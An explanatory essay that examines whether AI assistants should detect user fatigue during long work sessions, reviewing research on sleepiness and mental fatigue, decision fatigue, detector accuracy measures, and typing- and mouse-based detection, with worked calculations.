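# Should AI assistants detect and respond to user fatigue during long work sessions?

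## What fatigue is and how a detector is scored

An AI assistant that works with one person for hours receives signals about how fast the person types, how long they take to answer, how they word requests, and how quickly they approve its proposals. People type and decide differently when they are tired, so a designer could use these signals to guess whether the user is tired and have the assistant respond.

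A software developer is ten hours into a session with a coding assistant. The assistant asks them to approve a change that would delete a column from the company's live database. An older program may still need that column. In the morning the developer spent a minute or more on each approval, but now they take a few seconds, and their messages have shrunk to a word or two. They may be too tired to check the change properly, but they may also have checked it an hour ago, or learned over the day that the assistant's work is sound.

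People hold three views on what the assistant should do. Some want it to detect fatigue and act, by suggesting a break or requiring a second look before a change goes through. In *Will Break for Productivity*, Franklin, Hodas and Lerman (2017) argued that software should look for symptoms of fatigue and prompt people to take a break at a good moment, because people intent on finishing a task may miss the cues that they need one. They drew their list of symptoms from earlier research and had not yet tested it on users. Others would limit the assistant to reminders that the user has set, such as a warning after ten hours of work, so that the software doesn't have to guess the user's state of mind. A third group wants the assistant not to mention fatigue, because they think adults can decide when to stop and a wrong guess would interrupt and slightly insult the user.

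Part of this disagreement is about values, but much of it depends on whether fatigue is a single thing and how often a detector would be right.

### Sleepiness, mental fatigue and boredom

Sleepiness is the drive to sleep, which depends on hours awake, recent sleep and the body clock. Mental fatigue is a state after prolonged mental work in which further effort feels harder and performance may fall. The review *Fatigue in Aviation* traces it mainly to workload and to time on task, meaning how long a person has worked without a real break. A developer who slept well and started at eight can be mentally fatigued but not sleepy by six in the evening, while one who was up half the night with a child can be sleepy at ten in the morning before doing any work.

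Official definitions and research often treat fatigue and sleepiness as the same thing. The United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization lists sleep loss, long waking hours, the body clock and workload as causes of a single state. *Work Fatigue in a Non-Deployed Military Setting* criticizes studies of fatigue for frequently using measures of sleepiness. As recently as July 2026, Reeve, Sheaves and colleagues were still developing a questionnaire to distinguish the two, using answers from 6,706 adults (*Development and validation of the tiredness identification index*, 2026).

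The difference between drowsiness and mental fatigue matters to a designer because the remedies differ. Drowsiness gets worse with rest or inactivity, as Franklin and colleagues note from earlier work on pilots and drivers, while a restful break relieves mental fatigue. Sitting quietly for ten minutes might help a mentally fatigued developer but make a drowsy one sleepier.

Fatigue and drowsiness can even move in opposite directions. Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction*, gave 40 volunteers, mostly firefighters and police officers, easy and hard versions of three computer tasks. In one of them, people had to say whether a digit matched the one shown a few steps earlier. The hard version raised the average fatigue score from 0.38 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1 and cut drowsiness from 0.44 to 0.19.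 In a second experiment, the researchers woke 27 volunteers after about two hours of sleep. Drowsiness rose on every task, but the fatigue score showed no significant change. The rise in fatigue in the first experiment is weak evidence because the score included six questions about workload, which a harder task was bound to push up, but this problem doesn't affect the drop in drowsiness.

Boredom is also hard to separate from mental fatigue. In the opinion paper *Do All Paths Lead to Mental Fatigue*, Holgado, Sanabria and Place (2026) argue that their field has created a self-fulfilling prophecy, because researchers give people a long, dull task, ask only about mental fatigue, and then find it. When they tracked many feelings at once during such a task, boredom carried the most weight. The best reply is *A Comparison of Experimental Methods to Induce Mental Fatigue*, by Bach, Brandstetter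 and colleagues. Their 16-minute task, adjusted to each person, raised felt mental fatigue and slowed reactions without making people more bored or sleepy. So mental fatigue is distinct from boredom and sleepiness, at least in a task designed to isolate it. A ten-hour coding session isn't designed that way, and a developer at the end of one is probably some mixture of mentally fatigued, bored and sleepy.

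### The feeling, the bodily state and the work

Even excluding boredom and sleepiness, "fatigue" can mean how a person feels, what is happening in their body, or a drop in their performance. *Toward the unity of pathological and exertional fatigue* distinguishes the feeling from the drop in performance and allows that either can occur without the other.

In *Exploring associations of perceived mental fatigue and perceived energy with gait characteristics*, participants felt more fatigued after a 40-minute memory task, yet their reactions got faster during it. Accuracy fell in the easy version and rose in the harder one. Practice may have hidden some real decline, and extra effort can do the same. *An Electromyographic Analysis of the Effects of Cognitive Fatigue* attributes a similar result to extra effort, explaining that people feel tired partly because they are working harder to keep their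 performance steady.

Sleep loss and physiological readings don't settle the question either. The volunteers whom Rivas-Vidal and colleagues woke after two hours were short of sleep, but they did somewhat better on a simulated cockpit task than they had before bed, answering 90% of radio calls correctly, up from 80%. Practice probably helped here too, since they had already done the task once. Holgado and colleagues mention higher levels of glutamate, a chemical messenger in the brain, in people who did demanding mental work all day, but they warn against inferring a particular feeling from any physiological measure.

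The risk to the database depends on the developer's performance, meaning whether they would now miss an error that they would have caught at ten in the morning. A developer who feels exhausted but still checks the change carefully does not put it at risk. Whether long sessions damage judgment is a separate question, and researchers still disagree about decision fatigue, the claim that making many decisions in a row worsens the later ones.

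### The usual yardsticks

Three measures turn up again and again in this research.

The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale is a single question with nine answers, from "extremely alert" (1) to fighting sleep (9). Åkerstedt, who devised the scale with colleagues, reports in *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)* (2024) that drivers who rated themselves 9 had a 25% risk of crossing a lane marking within five minutes on a rural road.

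The Psychomotor Vigilance Test measures reaction time and usually lasts ten minutes. A counter appears on a screen at random intervals of one to nine seconds, and the person presses a button as fast as possible. *Classifying attentional vulnerability to total sleep deprivation using baseline features* counts any response slower than half a second as a lapse, which is common practice.

A camera can measure eye closure without interrupting anyone. Researchers usually express it as PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyes are more than 80% closed. *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023), a review, reports that PERCLOS tracks lapses on the vigilance test better than most other measures but often misses moderate drowsiness. In one driving study, people aged 50 to 65 were worse at staying in their lane after 29 hours awake, but their eye closure did not change.

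All three grew out of research on sleep loss and driving, and none measures whether a person can still read a database change critically.

### Sensitivity, specificity, base rate and AUC

A detector usually produces a score, and the designer picks a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. In an invented example, an assistant checks 100 users once each, and 20 of them are tired enough for their work to suffer.

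| | Flagged | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Alert | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of tired users whom the detector flags, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Specificity is the share of alert users whom it does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. The base rate is the share of checks at which the user is impaired, here 20%. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 14 of 22, and it depends heavily on the base rate.

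A sensitivity figure means little without the matching specificity, since a detector that flags everybody catches every tired user. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires carmakers to test their drowsiness warnings on human drivers, and a system passes if its average sensitivity exceeds 40%, or 35% on an open road. The regulation defines a false positive but sets no limit on how many a system may produce.

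Lowering the threshold catches more of the tired users but also disturbs more of the alert ones. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen tired case a higher score than a randomly chosen alert one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

Many studies report no AUC, only how far apart the tired and alert groups were on average. The usual measure of that gap is the effect size *d*, the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread within a group. If the scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with equal spread, then

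AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, so that Φ(0) is one half. The √2 is there because both people in the random pair vary. The difference between their scores averages *d* standard deviations, but its own spread is √2 times that of a single score.

By the convention that Rivas-Vidal and colleagues follow, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The formula turns these into AUCs of 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71. So an effect that psychologists call large still gives a detector that ranks the pair wrongly 29% of the time. (Studies that test the same people twice often divide by the spread of the individual changes instead. That *d* does not belong in this formula.)

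Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake*, followed 366 first-year doctors in the United States and compared each doctor's typing speed with that doctor's own baseline. Speed peaked about 7.5 hours after waking, at roughly 0.1 standard deviations above the doctor's average, and had fallen to roughly 0.1 below it by 15.3 hours. This small gap, about 0.2 standard deviations, gives an AUC of about 0.56. With the threshold set to flag 10% of alert sessions, a detector built on speed alone would flag about 14% of tired ones. The detector in the table would need a gap of about 1.8 standard deviations, nine times as large.

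### Why the fatigue label limits the detector

All of these scores depend on knowing who was tired. In practice, researchers choose a fatigue label, the measure that the detector must match, and use it both to train the detector and to score it. The scores therefore can't reveal errors in the label.

Suppose the 100 users in the earlier example are labeled by self-rating, and five of the 20 tired users rate themselves fine while five alert users rate themselves tired. Measured against these labels, a detector that found every truly tired user and no one else would score only 75% for sensitivity and 94% for specificity. A detector that reproduced the ratings would score 100% on both, but it would miss five tired users and leave them to approve their database changes.

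Åkerstedt found self-ratings by far the most sensitive sign of declining performance, particularly in driving, and he agrees with the sleep researcher Jim Horne that "people know when they are sleepy". He adds that colleagues hotly contested this. *Data Fusion to Develop a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* reached the opposite conclusion from its own experiments and averaged each driver's rating with those of two trained observers. In a study of 16 women described in *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research*, ratings on the Karolinska scale correlated moderately (0.56) with slower reactions, lapses and brain activity. Åkerstedt's most striking evidence comes from the top of the scale, where drivers are struggling to keep their eyes open. A developer at the end of a long day is more likely to be near the middle, where self-ratings are less reliable.

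*Data Fusion* counted scores of 7 and above as drowsy and 5 and below as alert, and left out the scores in between. This made the training data clean but excluded the hardest cases, which are the ones an assistant would meet most often. The European Commission's rules produce an odd result when a test driver's successive ratings are 7, 8 and 7. If the car gave a warning, the manufacturer counts a success. If it gave none, the manufacturer records a correct silence and notes an outlier, so the sensitivity figure doesn't include a miss.

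Objective labels don't rely on people judging their own fatigue, but they have other problems. Fang and colleagues used hours since waking, with no self-rating or reaction test. The count restarts after a nap, so a doctor who dozed briefly at the end of a night shift gets the same label as someone who has just got up. Even a detector that matched this label perfectly would give the assistant no more information than a clock and the user's waking time. The psychomotor vigilance test measures something closer to performance, and researchers often call it a gold standard for the effects of sleep loss. A three-minute version might fit into a working day, but *The 3-Minute Psychomotor Vigilance Test Demonstrates Inadequate Convergent Validity* reports that it does not agree well enough with the ten-minute version.

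For the developer's case, the label should record whether, late in a session, people approve changes they would have rejected when fresh. This label is the hardest to collect, because someone has to review the approvals afterward, and a bad change to a database may go unnoticed for weeks.

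## Whether judgment declines during long work sessions

A fatigue detector is only worth building if people's decisions get worse as they tire. There is strong evidence that this happens when people are short of sleep. The evidence is much weaker for people who slept well but have worked for a long time, and the most careful large test found almost no change in their decisions.

### Short nights and long waking hours

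*Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) describes an experiment in which 36 healthy adults spent 20 days in a laboratory. After three nights with eight hours in bed, they were split into groups of 9 to 13 that had four, six or eight hours in bed for the next 14 nights. They took the ten-minute vigilance test every two hours during the day. Lapses of attention increased from day to day in the four-hour and six-hour groups, faster in the four-hour group, but hardly increased in the eight-hour group. By the end, the four-hour and six-hour groups were doing as badly as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep.

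The volunteers' ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first, then nearly leveled off while their performance kept falling. The ratings did not clearly differ between the six-hour and four-hour groups.

This is the best argument for having something other than the user detect fatigue. People deciding whether to carry on go by how sleepy they feel, and in this experiment that feeling stopped keeping pace with their impairment. A developer who has slept six hours a night for two weeks may sincerely report being fine. A brain-activity monitor might not have done any better. The slow waves that Van Dongen and his colleagues took as a marker of sleepiness increased no faster in the short sleepers than in the other participants, though they had usable recordings from only six people per group.

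In another experiment, though, participants' ratings of how they felt and their performance on reaction tests worsened broadly in step over seven days of restricted sleep. The ratings tended to change about a day earlier.

A person's rating of their own alertness is only a partial guide to their performance at that moment. In *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness*, Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues (2016) had 17 volunteers live for weeks without any clue to the time, on artificial "days" of almost 43 hours, to separate the effect of the body clock from that of hours awake. Self-rated alertness was the best single predictor of reaction time, ahead of hours awake, accumulated sleep loss and body-clock time. But it accounted for only a little over half of the variation, and even when people's ratings were in the top fifth, they had at least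 one lapse in 56% of the tests. The other three measures, which don't require asking the person anything, together accounted for 66% of the variation, and all four accounted for 73%.

It is therefore worth asking users how they feel and knowing how they slept. The 73% also depended on allowing for differences between individuals. A single curve for everyone accounted for only 40%, which is a good reason to compare users with their own baseline. The ratings were least reliable in people who had built up a sleep debt and were working through their biological night, even if they had woken only a few hours before. An example would be an engineer who gets up at two in the morning to fix a broken server after a week of bad nights.

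A more recent experiment complicates the argument. Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, randomly assigned 182 people to stay awake for a night or sleep normally. The next day, everyone took five short tests three times and rated their own performance after each one. The sleep-deprived group rated themselves lower, which was accurate on average because they did slightly worse on most of the tests. But their individual ratings were little better than chance, with only 55% falling on the correct side of the median, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

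But the rested group reached only 59%. Sleep loss did little harm to people's self-knowledge because they had little to begin with. I doubt this fully holds outside the laboratory, but if it does, an outside check on the work would help a rested user nearly as much as a tired one, and the case for it would no longer depend on detecting fatigue.

The tests were new to the participants and lasted a few minutes at most. The scoring compared participants with one another instead of with their own usual performance. A developer who has reviewed code for years may well be a better judge of their own work.

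Most of these results also concern attention, and checking a database change takes reasoning too. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* reports that sleep loss affects alertness and sustained attention more than working memory, which holds several facts in mind, and executive functions such as planning. Consistent with this, Sundelin's volunteers reacted more slowly after a night awake, but the median score on the working-memory test was 80% in both groups at every session. A developer short of sleep is probably more likely to miss the line that deletes the column than to read it and misunderstand it.

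Long waking hours impair performance even without a string of short nights. In an experiment, 39 transport workers and soldiers did as badly on some tests after 17 to 19 hours awake as they did at a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, or worse. Van Dongen's team estimated from its own data that lapses increase almost linearly with each hour awake beyond about 15.8 in a day, and that these excess hours add up across days. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake for 18, and so accumulates 2.2 excess hours a day, or about 30 in two weeks.

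This research covers little of an ordinary long session. A developer who gets up at 7 a.m. after a good night's sleep reaches the estimated 15.8 hours awake just before 11 p.m. At 6 p.m., ten hours into a session that began at 8 a.m., they have been awake for only 11 hours, so any decline in their judgment by then must come from the work.

### The parole study and its critics

The best-known evidence that making decisions wears people out comes from Israeli parole hearings. In 2011 Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported that judges were much more likely to grant parole to prisoners they saw in the morning or after a food break. They regarded the order of cases as more or less random, and concluded that a run of hard decisions had pushed the judges toward the safe and easy answer of denying parole.

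*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the dispute that followed. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the original analysis had overlooked other factors, including how the cases were ordered. If weaker cases tend to come up late in a session, the approval rate will fall even if the judge isn't tired. Danziger and his coauthors replied that the pattern persisted. Glöckner later used simulations to argue that they had overestimated its size. An unpublished follow-up on the same idea found a weaker effect, and studies of other courts have had mixed results.

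Almost any change in people's decisions over a day can be attributed to decision fatigue. Researchers have applied the term to doctors who prescribe more antibiotics late in the day, surgeons who recommend fewer operations, and financial analysts who issue rounder forecasts. Andersson and colleagues object that the direction of the effect is seldom obvious beforehand but easy to explain afterward. If fatigue pushes people toward the easy answer, for example, that answer is no for a parole judge but yes for a developer whose assistant is waiting.

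Choudhury and Saravanan (2026), by contrast, treat decision fatigue as established in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*. They searched 1,027 records, kept 23 studies, and derived ten causes of decision fatigue from them. In one example, which is close to the developer's situation, German car buyers who had initially wanted to customize an Audi became more likely to accept the default options after a series of complicated choices.

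However, the review can't settle whether the effect is real. It assessed quality with a checklist for qualitative research, which covers such things as whether the participants' voices come through, and used it even for a statistical analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts. The checklist doesn't cover the questions that matter most here, which are whether the researchers fixed their analysis in advance and whether different cases come up at different times of day.

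### A depleted resource or a rising cost

The idea of decision fatigue grew out of ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited mental resource that runs down with use. Choudhury and Saravanan acknowledge that preregistered tests, in which researchers commit to their method and analysis before collecting data, failed to reproduce the theory's standard result. These tests included large replications that many laboratories ran together.

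The main rival explanation is that concentrating on one thing means giving up whatever else the mind could be doing, and that this sacrifice feels greater the longer a person works. People then put in less effort wherever the likely benefit no longer seems to justify it. They skim or fall back on their usual answer, although they could still do the job properly.

Both accounts predict that rest will help, but they differ on the effects of incentives and task switching. A reward can't restore a resource that has run out, but a large enough one should restore performance at once if people have only become less willing to make the effort. Switching from one demanding task to another shouldn't help someone whose general supply of self-control is low, but it may help someone who has grown tired of one task and finds the next more worthwhile.

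Andersson and colleagues build on a mathematical version of the cost account, the economic theory of rational inattention. It assumes that people weigh the cost of gathering information against the better decisions that the information allows. An invented example shows what it implies for the developer. Suppose that 5% of the assistant's proposed changes are bad, and that a right decision is worth 1 point and a wrong one nothing. If *p* is the share of all changes that the developer approves and *λ* is the cost of information, the chance of approving a bad change is

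*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)·e^(1/*λ*))

The best balance between the effort and benefit of checking determines *p*, so the developer can't choose it freely. At an effort level of 0.2, the developer does best by approving 95.6% of all changes, and 13% of the bad ones get through. If tiredness raises the effort level to 0.3, the approval rate rises to 98.3%, and 68% of the bad changes get through. Above about 0.34, checking is no longer worthwhile, and the developer approves everything.

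The approval rate rises by less than three percentage points while the share of missed errors rises fivefold, so a log of approvals could look almost normal even as checking gets much worse. Because only the ratio of the benefit of checking to the effort it takes matters, raising the stakes has the same effect as reducing the effort. On this account, a developer who learns that the column holds customers' payment records should start checking properly again, even after ten hours.

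### The Swedish nurse line

Andersson and colleagues tested the theory on 1177, Sweden's telephone line for medical advice. Nurses there take one call after another and rate how urgently each patient needs to see someone in person, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). The researchers reasoned that if fatigue makes gathering information take more effort, tired nurses should more often give the rating they usually give for that type of complaint. They should also give higher ratings on average, because ruling out a serious illness takes more questions than sending the patient to a doctor. Earlier research on nurses had reported such a rise in urgency with time since the last break.

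The study was a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the new data. They had developed the plan using a pilot set of 203,100 judgments. The new data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses in the autumns of 2021 and 2022.

Nurses' urgency ratings rose over the day in both the pilot data and the new data. In the new data, nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Decision fatigue would predict this rise, but nurses who never tired would show it too, because the calls themselves probably change over the day. Local clinics close, and someone who rings at midnight is likely to have a more pressing problem than someone who rings after breakfast.

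To get around this, the researchers compared nurses working at the same hour, between one and five in the afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. On average, the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and handled about four. Both groups took calls from the same pool in an essentially random order. The researchers also compared busy runs of at least five calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes.

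| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Difference when more tired (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 hours into shift against 0.6 | Usual rating | 6,158 | Odds 7% higher (6% lower to 20% higher) | 67 |
| 6.5 hours into shift against 0.6 | Urgency | 9,648 | 0.05 standard deviations higher (0.00 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Before a break against after | Usual rating | 2,779 | Odds 9% lower (23% lower to 6% higher) | 26 |
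| Before a break against after | Urgency | 3,794 | 0.04 standard deviations lower (0.10 lower to 0.02 higher) | 48 |

A Bayes factor of 22 means that the results are 22 times as likely if fatigue has no effect as they are if it has the predicted effect. All four tests favored no effect, and the small differences before breaks were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The nurses' requests for a second opinion hardly changed either. Calls were very slightly shorter late in a shift and longer before a break.

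The Bayes factor of 22 overstates the evidence against an effect of fatigue. A Bayes factor depends on which effects the researchers treat as plausible if fatigue does matter. They used a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, although the scale only runs from 0 to 4. Most of that curve covers impossible effects, which makes a small real effect look like a poor fit. With a curve scaled to the effect they hoped to detect, 0.2 standard deviations, the same estimate gives odds of roughly 1.4 to 1 in favor of a rise in urgency, which is close to even.

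The estimates are more convincing. Any rise in urgency after six hours of work is unlikely to exceed about 0.1 standard deviations. That converts to an AUC of about 0.53, so a detector identifying tired nurses from their urgency ratings would do barely better than guessing. This is good evidence against decision fatigue as a general effect that sets in within a few hours, so designers should not assume that every user is impaired by mid-afternoon.

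The study of nurses is weaker evidence about the developer. The nurses had a half-hour lunch and one or two shorter breaks, and most shifts lasted six to eight hours. They also used software that guided them through each patient's symptoms, which may have kept them from cutting their questioning short. The researchers did not directly measure how tired the nurses felt. They inferred breaks from gaps between calls, so some of the "rest" may have been paperwork.

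A bigger limitation is that the study did not check whether the ratings were right, and neither a usual rating nor a high one is necessarily a mistake. In the shift comparison, nurses gave their usual rating about half the time, and the interval leaves room for a rise of four or five percentage points. The numbers from the invented example don't apply to a medical advice line, but there too a small shift toward the usual answer can hide a large increase in missed errors if the cases that call for a different answer are rare. Changes that would break a live database are also rare, and a developer who approves them in a few seconds, with no break since lunch, is working under conditions that the nurse line was organized to prevent.

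## Detecting fatigue from typing and mouse movements

Typing and mouse movements are the simplest signals a fatigue detector could use, because software can time them to within a few milliseconds without reading what the user writes. Both change when people are tired, but in everyday use the change is small compared with how much one person's typing normally varies. The studies reporting high accuracy tested people under conditions an assistant will rarely encounter.

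### What the software records

The software records when each key goes down and when it comes back up. The hold time is the interval between the two, usually about a tenth of a second. The gap is the time between one key and the next. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* (2026) measures it from the release of one key to the press of the next, while studies of office typing often measure it from press to press.

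In *Psychomotor Impairment Detection via Finger Interactions with a Computer Keyboard*, Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues (2015) preferred to measure how long each key is held down rather than the gap between keystrokes. People release a key as soon as they feel it reach the bottom, so hold time depends less on what they are typing or how skilled they are than the gap does. For example, when a developer stops to think of a variable name, the gap gets longer but the hold time doesn't.

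Software can also count deletions, usually as a share of all key presses, but this measure is harder to interpret. Someone who deletes more may be making more mistakes, noticing them later, or rewording a sentence. Someone too tired to correct mistakes will delete less.

A program records the mouse pointer's position many times a second and calculates its speed, acceleration and distance traveled. It can also count reversals of direction and pauses over a button.

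### Comparing users with their own baseline

Raw typing speed depends mostly on who is typing. *Sparse Longitudinal Functional Principal Component Analysis for Episodic Ambulatory Behavioral Assessments* (Pai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the phone typing of the first-year doctors described earlier. About 90% of the variation in speed that its model captured was between doctors, and only 10% was between days for the same doctor.

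A detector therefore has to compare users with themselves. The simplest way is to subtract the user's average and divide by the user's standard deviation:

*z* = (today's value − usual value) / usual spread

Suppose the developer's gap between keys averages 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds between sessions. A session at 220 milliseconds has a *z* of 0.5. A more elaborate model combines many such measures. Training on sessions labeled for fatigue adjusts the weight on each measure until the model's scores match the labels as closely as possible.

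*Drowsiness Detection for Office-based Workload with Mouse and Keyboard Data* (Natnithikarat, Lamyai and colleagues, 2019) reports better predictions when sleepiness is measured against a person's baseline, but elapsed time alone would have predicted the changes about as well. Eighteen people checked mock bank transfers for an hour and rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale every three to eight minutes. A model that used hold times, deletions and mouse movements predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.36. When the researchers instead had it predict the change from each person's first rating, the correlation rose to 0.70. People got sleepier as the hour went on, and the change in their ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with time alone.

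A baseline also goes out of date. Pai and colleagues found that the doctors' average typing speed fell over the two months of the study, fastest near the start. The new job may have worn them down, or they may have begun writing different kinds of messages. A detector that took its baseline from the first week would treat either change as fatigue. *Multimodal User Authentication* notes that systems that recognize people by their typing rhythm perform worse when the user is tired, but also when the keyboard changes. If the developer unplugs the laptop at six and moves to the sofa, the keyboard changes just as fatigue sets in.

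### Typing and mouse use over a working day

In *Dynamics in typewriting performance reflect mental fatigue during real-life office work*, De Jong, Bonvanie and colleagues (2020) logged the typing of Dutch university staff for six weeks. To protect privacy, their software recorded the time of each key press but identified only the backspace key. They examined typing over continuous stretches of up to two hours.

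In the morning, the time between key presses barely changed, but backspaces rose by about 1.6 percentage points from the usual 8% or so of key presses. In the afternoon, backspaces rose by the same amount, and the time between key presses also grew by about 11.5 milliseconds. De Jong and colleagues suggest that people first keep up their speed by typing less accurately, and later lose both speed and accuracy. If so, a detector that only measures speed would miss the first stage.

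However, 11.5 milliseconds is only about 4% of the average gap, and the day of the week made nearly as much difference. The average gap was 301 milliseconds on Tuesdays and Wednesdays and 291 on Fridays, a difference few people would attribute to office workers being least tired on Fridays. The researchers did not measure fatigue separately in this study, although their earlier laboratory experiment had linked slower, less accurate typing to a change in brain activity associated with mental fatigue. They also sent participants feedback on their performance every working day, which may have affected their typing.

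The study could also use data from only 22 of the 45 people who enrolled, because it required more than 30 blocks of at least 45 minutes' continuous typing. Someone working with a coding assistant may never type for 45 minutes without stopping. By the tenth hour, the developer's messages are down to a word or two, so the assistant would have the least typing to measure when a warning would be most useful.

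Mouse movements would fill part of this gap if they were reliable. In *A Non-invasive Approach to Detect and Monitor Acute Mental Fatigue*, Pimenta, Carneiro and colleagues compared 20 researchers at the start and end of one working day. By the end, the pointer moved about 12% more slowly on average and hold times were about 9% longer. But the median gap between keys rose by nearly 80%, from 216 to 387 milliseconds, far more than de Jong and colleagues saw. I suspect the participants were doing different work in the evening, such as reading or composing instead of copying. Pimenta and colleagues assumed everyone was tired at the end of the day, so their data can't separate fatigue from a change of task.

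The task affects how people use the mouse. In *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (2026), people answering harder questions moved the pointer farther and hovered more. Under a time limit, they also moved it farther but hovered less. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*, a review, cites several studies in which mouse activity decreased as mental load rose. Many researchers have tried to detect stress from mouse use, but a large experiment found no clear, systematic link. In *Tracking stress via the computer mouse*, Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues (2021) gave 994 people four mouse tasks under high or low stress. None of this rules out a link with fatigue, but a designer would need to know what the user was doing before interpreting a slow pointer.

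### Sleep, hours awake and search queries

The largest study of typing and sleep, *Harnessing the Web for Population-Scale Physiological Sensing* (Althoff, Horvitz and colleagues, 2017), combined 75 million keystrokes and clicks from 31,793 Bing users with sleep records from their wristbands. Bing's search box sends a request to the server as the user types each letter, so the researchers could time keystrokes without installing anything.

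Keystroke times varied by 31% over the day and were longest around four in the morning. After a night with less than six hours in bed, people typed 1.2% more slowly than after two adequate nights. After two short nights in a row they were 4.8% slower, or about 11 milliseconds per key, and took six days to return to normal. (Part of that delay came from further short nights during the same week.)

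Clicks slowed sooner than keystrokes. Keystroke times held fairly steady for about six hours after the grogginess of waking wore off, while the time people took to choose a search result rose continuously. Althoff and colleagues attribute this to the different mental and physical demands of the two tasks. Choosing a result requires reading and judgment, as does approving a database change, so the developer's checking may slow some time before their typing does.

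These results are averages over thousands of people, and with 75 million observations even a tiny difference is detectable. They show that sleep affects typing, but not that you can tell how one person slept from a few minutes of their typing.

The study of doctors shows a wide gap between those two claims. Fang and colleagues analyzed 45,042 phone typing sessions. Even in the doctors' best hours, more than 40% of sessions were slower than the doctor's own average by at least 0.1 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that share rises only to about half at 15.3 hours. How often doctors deleted text hardly changed with time awake, perhaps because they delete to edit as well as to correct errors, and phones correct many errors automatically.

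Even the timing of the peak in typing speed depends on the analysis. Fang's team put it at 7.5 hours after waking when adjusting for the time of day, while Pai and colleagues put it at 3.4 hours without that adjustment.

### How many sessions a detector would need

The doctors' typing speed differed by only about 0.2 standard deviations between their best hours and 15.3 hours awake, hence the AUC of 0.56 for a single session. Averaging several sessions helps, because random variation partly cancels out while the difference due to fatigue remains. If the sessions are independent, the spread of the average shrinks with the square root of their number *n*, so

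AUC = Φ(0.2·√*n* / √2)

Reaching 0.80 requires 0.2·√*n* to be about 1.19, which takes about 35 sessions. The doctors had a median of three typing sessions a day, so collecting that many would take about 12 days, too long for the detector to catch tiredness on the evening it occurs.

The formula also assumes that a slow session makes the next one no more likely to be slow. In practice, one afternoon's sessions share a keyboard, a mood and a type of work. If *ρ* is the correlation between sessions in the same period, then

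AUC = Φ(0.2 / √(2·(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)))

| Sessions averaged | AUC if independent | AUC if *ρ* is 0.1 | Time needed at three a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | Under a day |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 2 days |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.64 | About a week |
| 35 | 0.80 | 0.66 | About 12 days |

With a correlation of 0.1, the AUC never exceeds 0.67, no matter how many sessions the detector averages. If the correlation is above about 0.03, the AUC cannot reach 0.80.

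A developer at a keyboard types more than a doctor on a phone. If the tired period is the last three hours of the day and each half hour counts as one session, the detector has six sessions to work with and reaches an AUC of 0.64 at best.

The calculation's other assumptions can bias the result in either direction. It assumes bell curves with equal spread and an exactly known baseline, and it compares the doctors' best hours with a late one. If the late hour is compared with a doctor's average hour instead, the difference is only about 0.1 standard deviations, and reaching 0.80 takes four times as many sessions.

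However, hours awake is a crude measure of fatigue. Some doctors were probably still sharp after 15 hours, and including their normal typing shrinks the measured difference, so the gap between impaired and unimpaired sessions could be well above 0.2. Fang and colleagues also show two doctors whose speed rose and fell at quite different times, and they argue for models fitted to each person. This is the best reason to keep working on typing, since a detector might suit the minority whose typing slows sharply. But Fang and colleagues did not test whether these individual patterns can predict a person's later sessions, and designers would still need a way to identify the users for whom a detector works.

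### Why laboratory results look so much better

Giancardo and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.93 and 0.91 in two rounds of testing at least a week apart. Their 14 volunteers typed for 15 minutes during the day, when they felt rested. That night, the researchers phoned them 70 to 80 minutes after they went to bed, when they were likely to be in deep sleep, and had them type for another 15 minutes. People woken at this point are groggy and clumsy for up to half an hour, a state known as sleep inertia. The researchers chose this state because it is easy to bring on in healthy people and briefly impairs them about as much as a night without sleep.

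This experiment tested people within minutes of waking them from deep sleep, when few people would be approving database changes, except perhaps engineers on call. Typing speed alone gave AUCs of 0.73 and 0.79, which correspond to a difference of about 0.9 to 1.1 standard deviations, four to six times the difference in the doctors' data. The longer samples also helped, because 15 minutes of typing gives a steadier average than the doctors' sessions, which averaged less than two and a half minutes.

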